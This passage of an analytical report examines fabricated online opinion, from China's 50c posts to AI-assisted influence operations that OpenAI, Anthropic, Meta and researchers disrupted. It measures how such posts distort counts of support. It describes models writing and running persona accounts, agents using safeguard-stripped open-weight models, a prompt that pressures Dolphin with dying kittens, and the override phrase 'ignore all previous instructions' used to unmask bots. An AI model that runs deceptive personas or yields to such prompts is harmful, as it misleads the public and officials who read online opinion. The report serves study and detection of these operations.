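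If an operator had added 800,000 such comments for repeal to the FCC's file, they would have been counted as unique, and measured opposition among unique comments would have dropped from 99.7% to about 50%. At the price per comment that the industry paid in 2017, this would have cost about $400,000. The filter would still have excluded the form letters that millions of real people signed.

### Government posts in China

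King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied posts that Chinese government staff write on instruction while posing as ordinary citizens. The writers are known as the "50c party", after a rumour that they earn half a yuan (about eight US cents) per post. In December 2014 an anonymous blogger released emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in the city of Ganzhou. Staff had emailed copies of their posts to the office to claim credit for them, which gave the researchers 43,757 posts known to be fabricated. More than 200 government agencies had written 99.3% of them. The researchers found no sign that the writers were paid per post, and concluded that they were people, not bots.

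Journalists, academics and Chinese internet users had mostly believed that these writers argued with critics of the government. Other users had accused various people of belonging to the 50c party, including a comedian and a former chief economist of the World Bank. Of 128 posts by people accused in this way, 65% argued or taunted foreign countries. In a random sample of 200 leaked posts, none did. About 80% of the leaked posts were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. People trying to spot government writers from public posts had been looking for the wrong kind of post.

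To check whether staff had sent in only their blandest posts, the researchers downloaded 167,977 posts from 498 accounts named in the emails, all on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. Cheerleading was again the largest category, at 51%, and argument made up 6%.

To find such accounts elsewhere without leaked emails, they picked accounts that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts and had no more than ten followers. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64% of the posts from these accounts were cheerleading.

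They then messaged accounts that fitted the rule, posing as ordinary users, and asked whether the owner had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term. Of those who replied, 59% said yes, compared with 57% of known government writers from the archive and 19% of a random sample of other users. The first two figures are close, which supports the rule. But only 6.5% of the people they messaged replied, and nearly a fifth of the presumably ordinary users also said yes.

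King and colleagues scaled up from the archive to the whole country in three steps.

| Area | Assumption | Fabricated posts in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked archive | None | 30,215 |
| Zhanggong | The archive holds the same share of posts as of suspected accounts (202 of 1,031) | 154,216 |
| Jiangxi province | As many posts per internet user as in Zhanggong | 10.65 million |
| China | As many posts per internet user as in Jiangxi | 448 million |

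The widely quoted figure of 448 million posts comes from a calculation whose last two steps are inconsistent. The provincial estimate implies about 20 million internet users in Jiangxi, but the national estimate divides by 14.68 million. Using Zhanggong district's rate of 0.531 posts per user throughout gives about 328 million. Both estimates also depend on data from Zhanggong alone, which has an unusually strong revolutionary history. "Hundreds of millions" is a reasonable reading of the result, which was published without a margin of error.

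They estimate that about 53% of the posts went to government websites and the other 212 million went to commercial sites, which carried about 80 billion posts. They report that 1 in every 178 commercial posts was fabricated, but 212 million out of 80 billion is about 1 in 380. The published ratio fits all 448 million fabricated posts, including those on government sites. Either way, fabricated posts made up less than 1% of posts on commercial sites, too few to distort a national count much.

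The posts were concentrated in time, which an annual average doesn't show. Within hours of riots in Shanshan, in the Xinjiang region, in 2013, the district reported to the city that it had created hundreds of posts about local economic development and President Xi Jinping's "China Dream". The share of fake posts on a given site on a given evening could be far higher than 1%.

King and colleagues infer that the aim was to distract people from anything that might lead to protest. They argue, mainly from the timing of the bursts, that propaganda staff were not just doing routine work. The Shanshan evening is good evidence for their view. Other bursts are weaker evidence, since Martyrs' Day itself is probably enough to explain 3,500 posts about martyrs around that date. The researchers also could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone.

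### Writing the evidence one reads

King and colleagues suggest that the government, despite having so many writers, leaves its critics unanswered because it needs to hear them. The central government oversees 2,862 counties and more than 41,000 townships, and local officials have strong reasons to hide their failures. The balance of praise and criticism on a particular issue in a particular place helps the central government judge those officials, and fabricated support would distort that information.

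They draw on the political scientist Martin Dimitrov, who has studied citizen complaints as a "barometer" of opinion for the ruling party in Communist Bulgaria. They also cite a field experiment by Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), which showed that Chinese local governments openly discuss uncontroversial matters with people on government websites. The experiment is evidence that officials answer people online, but the claim that the central government holds back fabricated arguments to protect what it learns is an inference from the content of the posts.

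Even if the central government shows restraint, the local offices that write the posts have their own interests. In the summer of 2014, Zhanggong's staff wrote more than 2,600 posts celebrating a central government subsidy for their region, while the local government held an online question-and-answer session for citizens. In other leaked posts, staff thanked the government for replacing villagers' mud-brick houses or hoped that the central government would send even more support. Another post announced a session at which Ganzhou's party secretary would hear residents' demands. An official in Beijing could conclude from these posts that residents liked the subsidy and wanted more, but the people who wrote them worked for the local government that stood to benefit.

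Beijing could correct for this if it knew which posts to discard. But the emails suggest that superiors learned about the posts only from the writers' own reports, and the writers had a motive to flatter.

How much fabricated posts distort the evidence depends on what the reader measures. A thousand posts about martyrs don't change the balance of opinion on a housing policy, but they lower the share of negative posts overall, so a ministry that tracked the general mood would partly be measuring posts its own staff wrote.

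The broadband companies may have fooled themselves in a similar way. They had hired firms to recruit real consumers, but two of those firms each fabricated responses for 1.5 million people, according to The Independent. If the companies believed the sign-ups were real, they overestimated their support by millions. Any firm that rewards its agents for favourable feedback runs this risk. A hotel chain that pays managers a bonus for good reviews will find it harder to learn which of its hotels are bad, though real guests' complaints will still be among the reviews.

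The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, responded to an early draft of the research with an editorial claiming that Chinese society generally agreed on the need for public opinion guidance. King and colleagues tested the claim on comments about the editorial. Among comments that took a position, 82% supported the policy on the newspaper's own site, but only 30% did on Weibo. The newspaper's nationalist readership may explain the whole gap, but an official who checked only the newspaper's site would have thought the editorial was right.

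## What AI companies report about operations they disrupted

The emails leaked from Zhanggong were useful because they tied particular posts to their authors. AI developers hold similar records. When an operator asks ChatGPT for fifty comments about a politician, investigators at OpenAI, its developer, can read both the request and the comments. OpenAI has reported on such operators since 2024, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has also published cases. Any researcher could study the Zhanggong emails, but the developers keep their records private and choose what to publish.

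### How an investigation works

An investigation starts with suspicious accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes using classifiers (programs that check requests and answers for signs of misuse) and tools that summarise large numbers of conversations so that investigators can spot patterns. Tips from other companies also help. A tip from Meta led OpenAI to a Russian operation in Africa, one of several cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

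Investigators then look at how the users behave. OpenAI attributed one group of accounts to China partly because the users wrote their prompts in Chinese, mostly during business hours in mainland China. Clues like these can suggest a country, but they rarely identify an employer. In another case, OpenAI could not independently verify a user's claim to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department.

The next step is to search public sites for the text the model produced. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Investigators who have the original text don't need to guess from its style whether a machine wrote it. A very short comment could match by coincidence, but a whole batch is very unlikely to. OpenAI couldn't establish how the tweets had reached accounts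 with no declared connection to Rybar.

OpenAI usually ends a case study by rating the operation on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, published. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* and OpenAI's case studies explain the scale's steps roughly as follows.

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
|---|---|
| 1 | One community or platform |
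| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media |
| 5 | Public comment by politicians |
| 6 | A policy response, violence or other concrete action |

The rating does not depend on how many fake accounts an operation runs or what share of a conversation they make up.

### The cases of 2024

OpenAI's report of May 2024 covered five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and Israel. None was rated above Category 2. The operators mixed AI-generated text with their own writing and copied memes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*. Some generated replies to their own posts, and some accidentally posted system messages that revealed the text was AI-generated.

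The Israeli operator was Stoic, a political marketing company in Tel Aviv that used OpenAI's models to write articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook, X and other sites. Meta removed 510 fake Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and a group connected with the company. Dark Reading reported that the pages had about 500 followers in total.

This failed as persuasion, but the number of followers matters less to someone who gauges opinion by counting voices. If 40% of 1,000 real people supported a position, adding 510 supportive accounts, the number Stoic had on Facebook, would raise apparent support to about 60%.

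Bans do not necessarily end an operation. Storm-2035 is Microsoft's name for an Iranian influence operation that OpenAI first disrupted in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Iranian influence nexus* (2025), the company banned five more accounts in February 2025, whose text had appeared on websites and social media accounts linked to Storm-2035 or to the Iranian operation in OpenAI's May 2024 report. Storm-2035 appeared again in OpenAI's June 2025 report. A Russian operation that behaved like a marketing company also returned a year after OpenAI exposed it, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

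### Two comment threads

OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, includes two cases in which readers can compare the number of comments an operation posted with the size of the thread.

OpenAI gave the name "Sneer Review" to an operation, probably Chinese, that wrote short comments in English, Chinese and Urdu. Typically, a main account posted and other accounts in the network replied. One target was Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in the province of Balochistan. An account linked to the operation posted a TikTok video that falsely accused her of appearing in a pornographic film. The operation generated 220 comments for the video, which displayed 199.

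OpenAI inferred only that most of the visible comments were AI-generated. The exact share can't be calculated from the numbers of generated and visible comments, because at least 21 of the generated comments never appeared and real viewers may have written some of the 199 visible ones. The share would be 55% if half of the generated comments appeared, and close to 100% if almost all of them did.

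The operation OpenAI named "High Five" supported the sitting president of the Philippines, Bongbong Marcos. Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company there, first had ChatGPT analyse posts about Marcos and suggest themes for replies. The company then asked ChatGPT for large batches of comments on each theme, usually of no more than ten words, in English and Taglish, a mix of English and Tagalog. Most of the comments praised Marcos or attacked his vice-president, Sara Duterte. Finally, it used ChatGPT to write sales pitches about the campaign.

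Dozens of TikTok accounts with 0 to 10 followers posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation ran. Facebook accounts, most of which had no friends, posted them under news reports by real outlets. The users said in their prompts that they aimed to inundate the comment sections. The operation generated several hundred comments for one ABS-CBN News report, but the post received about 23,000.

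To compare the two threads, suppose that 40% of real commenters support some position and that every fake comment does. With 110 fakes among 199 comments, observed support is 73%. With 500 fakes among 23,000 comments, it is 41%. An operator would need 4,500 fakes to reach 50% in the larger thread with the same number of real comments. High Five wrote thousands of comments, so it might have managed that by putting nearly all of them into one thread, but they would have been much easier to notice.

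The 41% figure depends on the other 22,500 comments being real. OpenAI could identify only the comments its own models wrote, and a heated thread about a president is an obvious target for rival operators.

A TikTok video with 199 comments is poor evidence of what a country thinks, but people can treat even a small thread as evidence once someone writes about it. Sneer Review also generated dozens of critical comments about "Reversed Front", a Taiwanese game in which players resist the Chinese Communist Party, and then a long article claiming that the game had met a widespread backlash. A reporter checking the article could have found the comments and taken them as confirmation, especially if the reporter was looking for posts to fit a theory, as many of McGregor's reporters did.

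The Sneer Review operation generated comments both praising and criticising the closure of the US Agency for International Development. This also makes it harder to guess which side fake comments favour. An observer who narrowed her estimate of real support by assuming that all the fake comments favoured one side would have been wrong, and she could not have discovered the mistake from the thread.

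### A model that ran the accounts

In both of those cases people used a model to write copy quickly. In the main case in Anthropic's report, a commercial operator ran more than 100 accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries, and gave each account a persona with its own political alignment. Claude wrote comments in the appropriate language and prompts for image-generation programs, and it also decided whether a persona should like, share, comment on or ignore someone else's post.

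The personas promoted moderate views over a long period. They did not try to go viral, and none of their content did. This approach probably made them harder to notice. A persona that likes some posts, ignores most and occasionally makes a mild comment looks much more like an ordinary user than an account that has no friends and posts ten-word slogans.

Anthropic reports that the personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. This may only mean that they liked or commented on those accounts' posts, so we can't infer much from it about how many people paid attention. But the operation affected more than comment counts, because each like from a persona made a real person's opinion look slightly more popular than it was.

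Of the developers' cases described here, this one comes closest to the malicious swarm described by Schroeder and colleagues. The accounts had lasting identities, worked towards common goals on two platforms and rarely needed a human to make individual decisions. But there were about a hundred accounts, while the *Science* article projects thousands. Anthropic found the clients' messages consistent with state-affiliated campaigns but did not confirm who was behind them.

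### Operators who also read public opinion

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT mainly to edit status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns against foreign politicians and against critics of the Chinese Communist Party in China and abroad. The user said the campaigns involved hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, more than 100 tactics, and Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen run on the operators' own machines.

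In mid-October 2025 a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, but the model refused. At the end of the month the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI searched the internet for a hashtag mentioned in the report and found small numbers of posts using it on X, Pixiv and Blogspot. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and no video on the YouTube channel that OpenAI found had more than four. The user claimed in the report that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

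None of these posts appeared to come from OpenAI's models. OpenAI learned of the campaign because someone used its models for help with the paperwork. An operator who used only open-weight models would have left OpenAI no evidence to find.

In one part of the plan, the user proposed creating email accounts in the names of invented foreign residents and sending complaints about immigration policy to Japanese politicians. This would work without a public audience if even one office read the emails and believed they reflected residents' views.

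Other tactics aimed to silence real people. According to the user, operators posted abusive replies to Hui Bo, a critic on X, provoked him into answering, then filed thousands of reports against his answers. They also claimed to have made dozens of copies of his account so that people searching for him would find the copies. OpenAI could not confirm the false reports, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that lookalike accounts appeared in search results. If the story is true, it resembles the harassment that Schroeder and colleagues expect from swarms.

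The people in these cases often read online speech as well as writing it. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) recounts that OpenAI's February 2025 report covered a China-linked tool whose makers said it sent the security services live reports about protests in the West. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign*, published in June 2026, describes one cluster of accounts that did both. Its users, again probably in China, requested batches of comments and cartoons attacking American tariffs and technology policy. One user described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a site.

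The same cluster asked ChatGPT to assess the public-opinion risk from protests, school bullying and petitions. It also asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse them in bulk and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but nothing on how to collect it.

A monitoring system of this kind would collect fake comments along with real ones unless somebody excluded the accounts that posted them. The users posted on X for foreign readers and seem to have been worried mainly about opinion inside China, so their system might never have collected their own comments, though it might have collected those of other departments. Beijing had the same problem with the posts from Zhanggong.

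### Placed articles and fake crowds

The highest ratings have gone to operations that got stories into the news. In one of two examples from OpenAI's February 2026 report, an operation called "Trolling Stone" used people in several countries to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. They created Facebook pages that posed as Argentine news outlets, posted articles there and commented on them from other accounts. One operator's instructions set a quota of 20 posts a day for each fake account. The posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but regional news sites ran some of the articles, which put the operation at the low end of Category 4.

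The second example was the African operation that Meta had flagged. It planted articles on news sites under the name of "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI found 53 articles under that name and no credible evidence that he exists. The operation's Facebook pages did badly (the largest had about 3,000 followers), but it also reached Category 4.

The pattern continued in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026. Its Iranian case, "Bogus Bylines", allows a fairly clean comparison because one operation used both articles and comments on the conflict between the United States and Iran. The operation used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles with about a dozen outlets. It also had ChatGPT write comments in English and Persian. These typically got views, likes and replies in single or double digits,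 many from the operation's own accounts, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2.

The Russian case, "Dark Clark", was the first that OpenAI rated Category 5. The operators set up a think tank in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators also claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. Polish media covered the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament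 then suggested banning the entry of people who professed support for Bandera, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

OpenAI concluded that campaigns to place false stories in established outlets appeared to have reached more people than campaigns that used fake accounts. This is plausible because, unlike a new account, a news site already has readers. But the ratings alone support this conclusion less than they seem to, because any article in a mainstream outlet puts an operation in Category 4, even if nobody reads it. KJZZ also describes the outlets that published the Iranian articles as small.

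For someone trying to learn what the public thinks, planted articles are also a lesser problem than crowds of fake personas. An article by Dr Godsin adds one false expert, whom a reader can look up, but doesn't create the appearance that a thousand Ghanaians share his view. The Category 5 rating came from a forged request to schools and an angry politician, without a crowd of personas, and the operators in the Russian operation mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors.

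### Does low engagement mean low harm?

Most of the operations with fake crowds got little response. Dark Reading described most of the May 2024 campaigns as feckless and quoted Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, who called text-based campaigns "largely ineffective" because people read so little online. This is a strong argument that the campaigns persuaded few people, since a comment can't persuade someone who never saw it, but they may still have done other harm.

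Software that collects posts about a topic counts them whether or not anyone else has read them. Of the six tweets the Rybar user generated with a single prompt, one had more than 150,000 views and another had 57. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the accounts' follower counts, which were over 600,000 and 827. In a count of tweets, these two are equal, and all six together look like the opinions of six people.

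The fake comments sent to the FCC in 2017 are a more serious example. They would presumably have been rated Category 1 on the day they were filed, since they all went to one government website and nobody needed to share them.

An observer could weight each comment by its likes or shares. This would have discarded most of High Five's comments, which received no engagement. But it would also discard many real people's comments, since comments on news stories often get no likes, and it would give more influence to the few users who already dominate online conversation. Operators can also fake likes. A Facebook video from Sneer Review had more than 1,000 likes, 21 shares and no comments, which OpenAI took as a sign of inauthentic engagement.

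Still, the optimists are right about large counts. Nothing in these cases suggests that an operation noticeably changed a measure of national opinion, and the High Five thread is decent evidence of how hard that is. Operations are more likely to distort a conversation with a few dozen or a few hundred participants, such as a thread about a little-known activist or a local planning consultation. Breakout ratings are also least informative for these small conversations, because an operation confined to one small forum gets the lowest score even if it wrote every post there.

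The ratings may also be low partly because OpenAI intervened early. It described Sneer Review as apparently in its infancy at the time of the bans. We don't know what the operation would have achieved in another year, or what similar operations achieved without interruption.

### What one company can and cannot see

A developer's published cases come only from operators it caught, and some kinds of operator are much easier to catch than others. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russians behind Dark Clark had used AI as a shortcut, and that this "helped get them caught". Operators who paste their performance reviews into an American chatbot are probably not among the most careful. If careful operators also build more convincing personas, the published cases will make AI personas look clumsier and less effective than they are.

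Each developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* reports that operators were increasingly using several companies' models. The user behind Dr Godsin asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini. OpenAI could tell that such images existed, but only Google would have records of how Gemini had made them.

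The reports do not show what share of all malicious operations the companies caught. OpenAI disrupted ten operations of various kinds in the three months before its June 2025 report, but nobody knows whether that was most of them or a small fraction. A higher number in a later report could mean more operations or better detection. The cases also do not give an observer enough information to estimate real support, because that requires an upper limit on the share of posts that are fake, and a count of known fakes gives only a lower limit. If at least 2% of a thread is known to be fake, the true share could still be 50%.

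Some of the most striking figures come from the operators themselves, who had reasons to exaggerate. The Iranian operators used a misleading calculation of their social media success. The Russians asked ChatGPT to find events in Latin America that they could claim credit for, whether or not they had been involved. The figures of hundreds of staff and thousands of accounts for the Chinese "cyber special operations" also come mostly from one user's status reports. OpenAI did find public traces of several of the tactics, including a website that published personal details of dissidents under the exact name the user had given. The user's reports are therefore fairly credible about what the operations did, but less certain about their size.

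The companies have interests too. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) presents the company's mission as building "democratic AI" and protecting people from authoritarian regimes, a description that suits a firm seeking friendly regulation in Washington. The report covers the Tech and Tariffs case and another, "Data Center Bandwagon", about the data centres on which OpenAI's business depends. OpenAI was also a target in the Tech and Tariffs case, where a network of X accounts had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI tied that network to the Chinese cluster because the accounts reposted one another and quoted the same tweet within hours, though none of the posts about stolen data appeared to come from its models. The evidence is reasonable, but OpenAI was investigating and reporting on an operation that had targeted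 it.

I would not dismiss the cases on that ground.

OpenAI has also named companies in Israel and the Philippines, which does little to support a story about authoritarian rivals, and outsiders have confirmed parts of its work. In August 2026 it banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). The institute's website listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The Council's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that none of them had heard of the institute.

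Researchers can make such checks when a developer publishes names, hashtags or screenshots that others can search for. Anthropic's summary of its influence-as-a-service case does not name the clients or any of the roughly 100 personas, so researchers would have little to search for if they wanted to know whether the personas had distorted a particular debate.

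## Networks found by platforms, journalists and outside researchers

OpenAI learned of the campaign against Takaichi only because someone asked ChatGPT to edit a report about it. The companies that hosted the posts were better placed to find them, because a platform such as Instagram or X can monitor the behavior of every account on its site, whichever model writes the posts. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer seeing how they are used. Journalists and academics see only what is public, but they can compare platforms and choose what to publish. None of these investigators can read an operator's prompts, so they have to infer who runs an account and whether a model writes its posts.

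### Bots that posted their own refusals

In the first large case, some bots revealed themselves by tweeting ChatGPT's refusals. When a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT gave a stock reply that described it as an AI language model. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model" over nearly seven months and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of these accounts by hand and judged that 76 probably belonged to people who were quoting or sharing ChatGPT's answers. At that rate, deleting every account that had used the phrase would have removed about three people for each bot.

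Many of the bot-like accounts linked to the same three websites, including fox8.news. Yang and Menczer followed those links to find 1,140 accounts, which they named the "fox8" botnet. The accounts used stolen selfies, mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and were about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as other accounts that had posted the phrase. Software designed to recognise machine-written text could not reliably tell them from human accounts.

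The figure of 1,140 is a minimum. Those accounts and the 7,972 that the paper uses for comparison add up to 9,112, so every account counted as part of fox8 had posted the telltale phrase. Any account in the network that never posted it would have been missed. The hand-checked sample also suggests that about 2,200 of the 9,112 accounts were bots, roughly twice the number in fox8, though a sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate.

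Unlike fox8, which was selling something, the network described in *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) was political. At least 686 accounts on X had posted more than 130,000 replies to real users since January 2024, most of them supporting Republicans or, as camouflage, talking about sport. The network also took sides in Republican primaries, with more than 1,200 posts about a Senate race in Ohio and more than 2,800 about a congressional race in Arizona. The candidates it backed lost both. It received only one like or repost for every 23 replies, but Linvill and Warren thought it aimed to make support look more common than it was, which only requires the replies to be visible.

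Linvill and Warren don't explain how they first noticed the network, but they learned a lot about it from scraps of instructions that the accounts posted by mistake. In May 2024 one account told a senator that it was an AI language model trained by OpenAI. From June the posts showed signs of coming from Dolphin, an open-weight model tuned to refuse fewer requests. Some mentioned saving kittens, which matched a published prompt that tells Dolphin a kitten will die each time it refuses. After the switch to Dolphin, OpenAI would have had no record of what the network wrote, but anyone could still read the posts on X. Linvill and Warren thought the operator was probably American and too well organised to be a lone enthusiast, but they could not say who it was.

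Slips like these are easy to prevent. A simple filter would have blocked almost every post that exposed fox8, and a model with its safeguards removed produces fewer refusals that could be posted. In 2024, the security firm CyberCX linked Green Cicada, a network of about 5,000 accounts on X, to China. The network produced fewer malformed posts as its operators corrected their errors, according to TechNadu's *5,000 Fake Accounts on X Controlled by AI Used in Disinformation Campaign*. Murray, Linvill and Warren (2026), in *A New Brood*, reported that the network had returned, with accounts that claimed to be Australian, American or Filipino. The evidence this time was how the accounts coordinated their messages and how the text was structured.

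Other giveaways are no more durable. DW, the German broadcaster, described users who exposed bots by replying "ignore all previous instructions" and asking for a poem. This wouldn't have worked on the 2024 Clemson network, whose accounts didn't answer replies. The Insider reported that a quarter of the posts in another American network appeared at more than 200 words per minute, faster than people type, but an operator can fix that by adding a delay. Two Six Technologies' *More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis of pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026, concludes that the accounts increasingly behave like humans. The firm builds tools to find such accounts, so it has some interest in this conclusion, but the history of Green Cicada is consistent with it.

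### Agents that ran their own accounts

In September 2026 the New York Times reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had handed much of this work to AI agents, programs that use a model to operate software and complete tasks on their own. According to the version in The Indian Express, the groups downloaded Chinese open-weight models, in most cases with the safeguards switched off, and deployed hundreds of agents. The agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and quickly filled them with false posts about politics and current events. A longer version, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), adds that the agents coordinated the accounts' messages, and describes the campaigns as crude.

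Much of this comes from US officials whom the Times did not name because they were not authorised to speak. Readers can't check these officials' claims, but comparing them with what Meta and one of the Israeli companies said on the record makes the agents look less independent than the headlines suggested.

The Iranian campaign worried the officials most. They said that nearly 80,000 people had followed its agent-generated accounts, which posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and shared memes against the Republican Party. Three weeks earlier, Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) had described what is almost certainly the same network, with the same disguise and politics. It consisted of 35 accounts, and 79,400 accounts followed it on Instagram. Meta said the operators had used AI to create some of the content and had asked politicians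 and news outlets to collaborate, without success.

People may have done much of the work, so the large follower count is not evidence that agents can run a campaign unaided. Meta may also have seen only part of the operation. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) says the company had not yet seen attackers use agents "extensively at scale", though it had begun to find AI built into automated systems that needed little human help. The Iranian network added only 35 to a count of voices, and Meta called the engagement "meaningful but limited".

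The better-documented campaign involved thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election. US officials traced them to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. "IntelEye does not operate influence campaigns," its co-founder Maor Sellek told the Times. He said the company had been testing how people could misuse models with weak safeguards, but he confirmed most of the facts. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and gave control of them to agents using a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The agents commented on posts to attract engagement, in his view not very successfully.

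According to the Israeli news site ynet, Sellek also said that the model chose its own topics and wording, and that IntelEye should have told the platforms about the experiment. Meta called the experiment an apparently coordinated attempt to create fake accounts on several platforms, and said its automated systems had removed most of the accounts. If Sellek is right, the agents chose what to say but did not open the accounts, so they did not handle every stage.

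I can't tell whether IntelEye was doing research, but the effect on anyone reading Israeli opinion that summer was the same either way. The accounts posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu, the prime minister. Even an equal split between the two sides distorts the apparent balance of opinion unless real opinion is also evenly split. If 400 of 1,000 real commenters support him and 1,000 agents divide equally, observed support is 45% instead of 40%, and a clear majority against him looks like a close contest.

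Advertising is weaker evidence than any of the evidence above. Vinci mentions in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* that the Chinese company GoLaxy has advertised AI tools for influence operations. An advertisement shows only what a company hopes to sell, and the operators in OpenAI's cases often exaggerated what they could do.

### Politics or spam

In April 2026 the Times reported that it had identified at least 304 TikTok accounts since January that used AI-generated influencers to promote Donald Trump. The influencers appeared as attractive men and women and talked to the camera about the war in Iran, abortion and pop culture. The Decoder's *AI-generated influencers flood social media with pro-Trump content ahead of midterms* reports that some accounts had more than 35,000 followers and that single posts reached over half a million views. Trump shared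 a video from one of the accounts. Researchers at Purdue University found a dozen more accounts on three platforms, and an analyst at the security firm Alethea found nine on YouTube.

TikTok said there was "zero indication of covert influence operations" and called the accounts spam from people chasing engagement. The Times pointed to clusters of accounts that shared wording, profile pictures and sound effects, and to accounts that followed one another. That is good evidence of common control but little evidence of motive, since a spammer would also save effort by reusing a character. Nobody found a similar left-wing network, which is consistent with either a political campaign or a business that had discovered which videos got the most clicks.

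The co-founder of an AI advertising company estimated that each post cost $1 to $3 and that one person could do the work. At that price, one daily post from each of the 304 accounts would cost about $300 to $900 a day in total.

The dispute over the owner's motive matters to prosecutors and to TikTok, which must decide which rule the accounts broke, but the motive doesn't change how much the accounts distort a count of support. If 500 of 1,000 real accounts in a sample support Trump, adding these 304 raises apparent support from 50% to 62%, whether their owner wants him to win or wants to sell advertising. In the contamination formula, ε and f are the same in both cases.

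Motive can still help predict what fake accounts will do next. A campaigner will keep supporting a losing cause, while a spammer posts whatever draws an audience and so exaggerates what is already popular. Media Confidential's *Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (2026) noted that many of the 304 accounts have since vanished. Anyone who tracked pro-Trump accounts on TikTok that winter could have recorded a surge of enthusiasm followed by a collapse, even if no real person had changed their mind.

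### What platforms remove

The distinction between politics and spam also affects what gets into the official record. Meta reports influence operations as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and says it acts on deception and coordination rather than the content of posts, so it doesn't matter whether a model wrote them. But the largest numbers in its August 2026 report are in the chapter on fraud. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and it believes the owner was storing them for later use because older accounts look more trustworthy. Dormant accounts don't distort a count, but they show how an operator can acquire many accounts at short notice, as IntelEye did when it bought 10,000.

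Political networks are usually far smaller. In March 2026 Meta reported removing 727 Facebook and Instagram accounts linked to Iran that targeted Azerbaijan. The operation had been active since 2022 and had about 4,000 followers on Facebook and 34,000 on Instagram (Novruz, 2026, *Meta removes Iran-linked network targeting Azerbaijan in latest threat report*). The personas had families, degrees and jobs, according to Meta's description, which the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika quotes. Some posed as members of the Azerbaijani diaspora in Moscow. They commented under posts from BBC News and Radio Liberty, where a reader might well look for the views of ordinary Azerbaijanis.

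Outsiders find networks of similar size without access to a platform's records. *Chinese Online Influence Operation Spreads Anti-American Conspiracy Claims* (2026), by the Washington think tank FDD, describes more than 330 fake accounts that are probably linked to China. The accounts claimed, among other things, that Takaichi is a corrupt militarist. She was also the target of the campaign that the OpenAI user had described, but that alone doesn't show that the two are connected.

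Estimates of how many operations use AI differ widely. Meta told Axios that it finds AI in virtually every influence network it disrupts. *Why Europe’s Safeguards Against AI Disinformation Won’t Stop Russia’s Next Move* (Mako, 2026) reports that the European Union's diplomatic service found AI in a quarter of the operations it detected in 2025. The use of AI may have grown between the two estimates, and platforms can also see more than diplomats can. Neither figure measures what share of online speech is contaminated, because an operation that uses AI for one cartoon counts the same as one that runs 1,000 personas.

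### More posts, but more influence?

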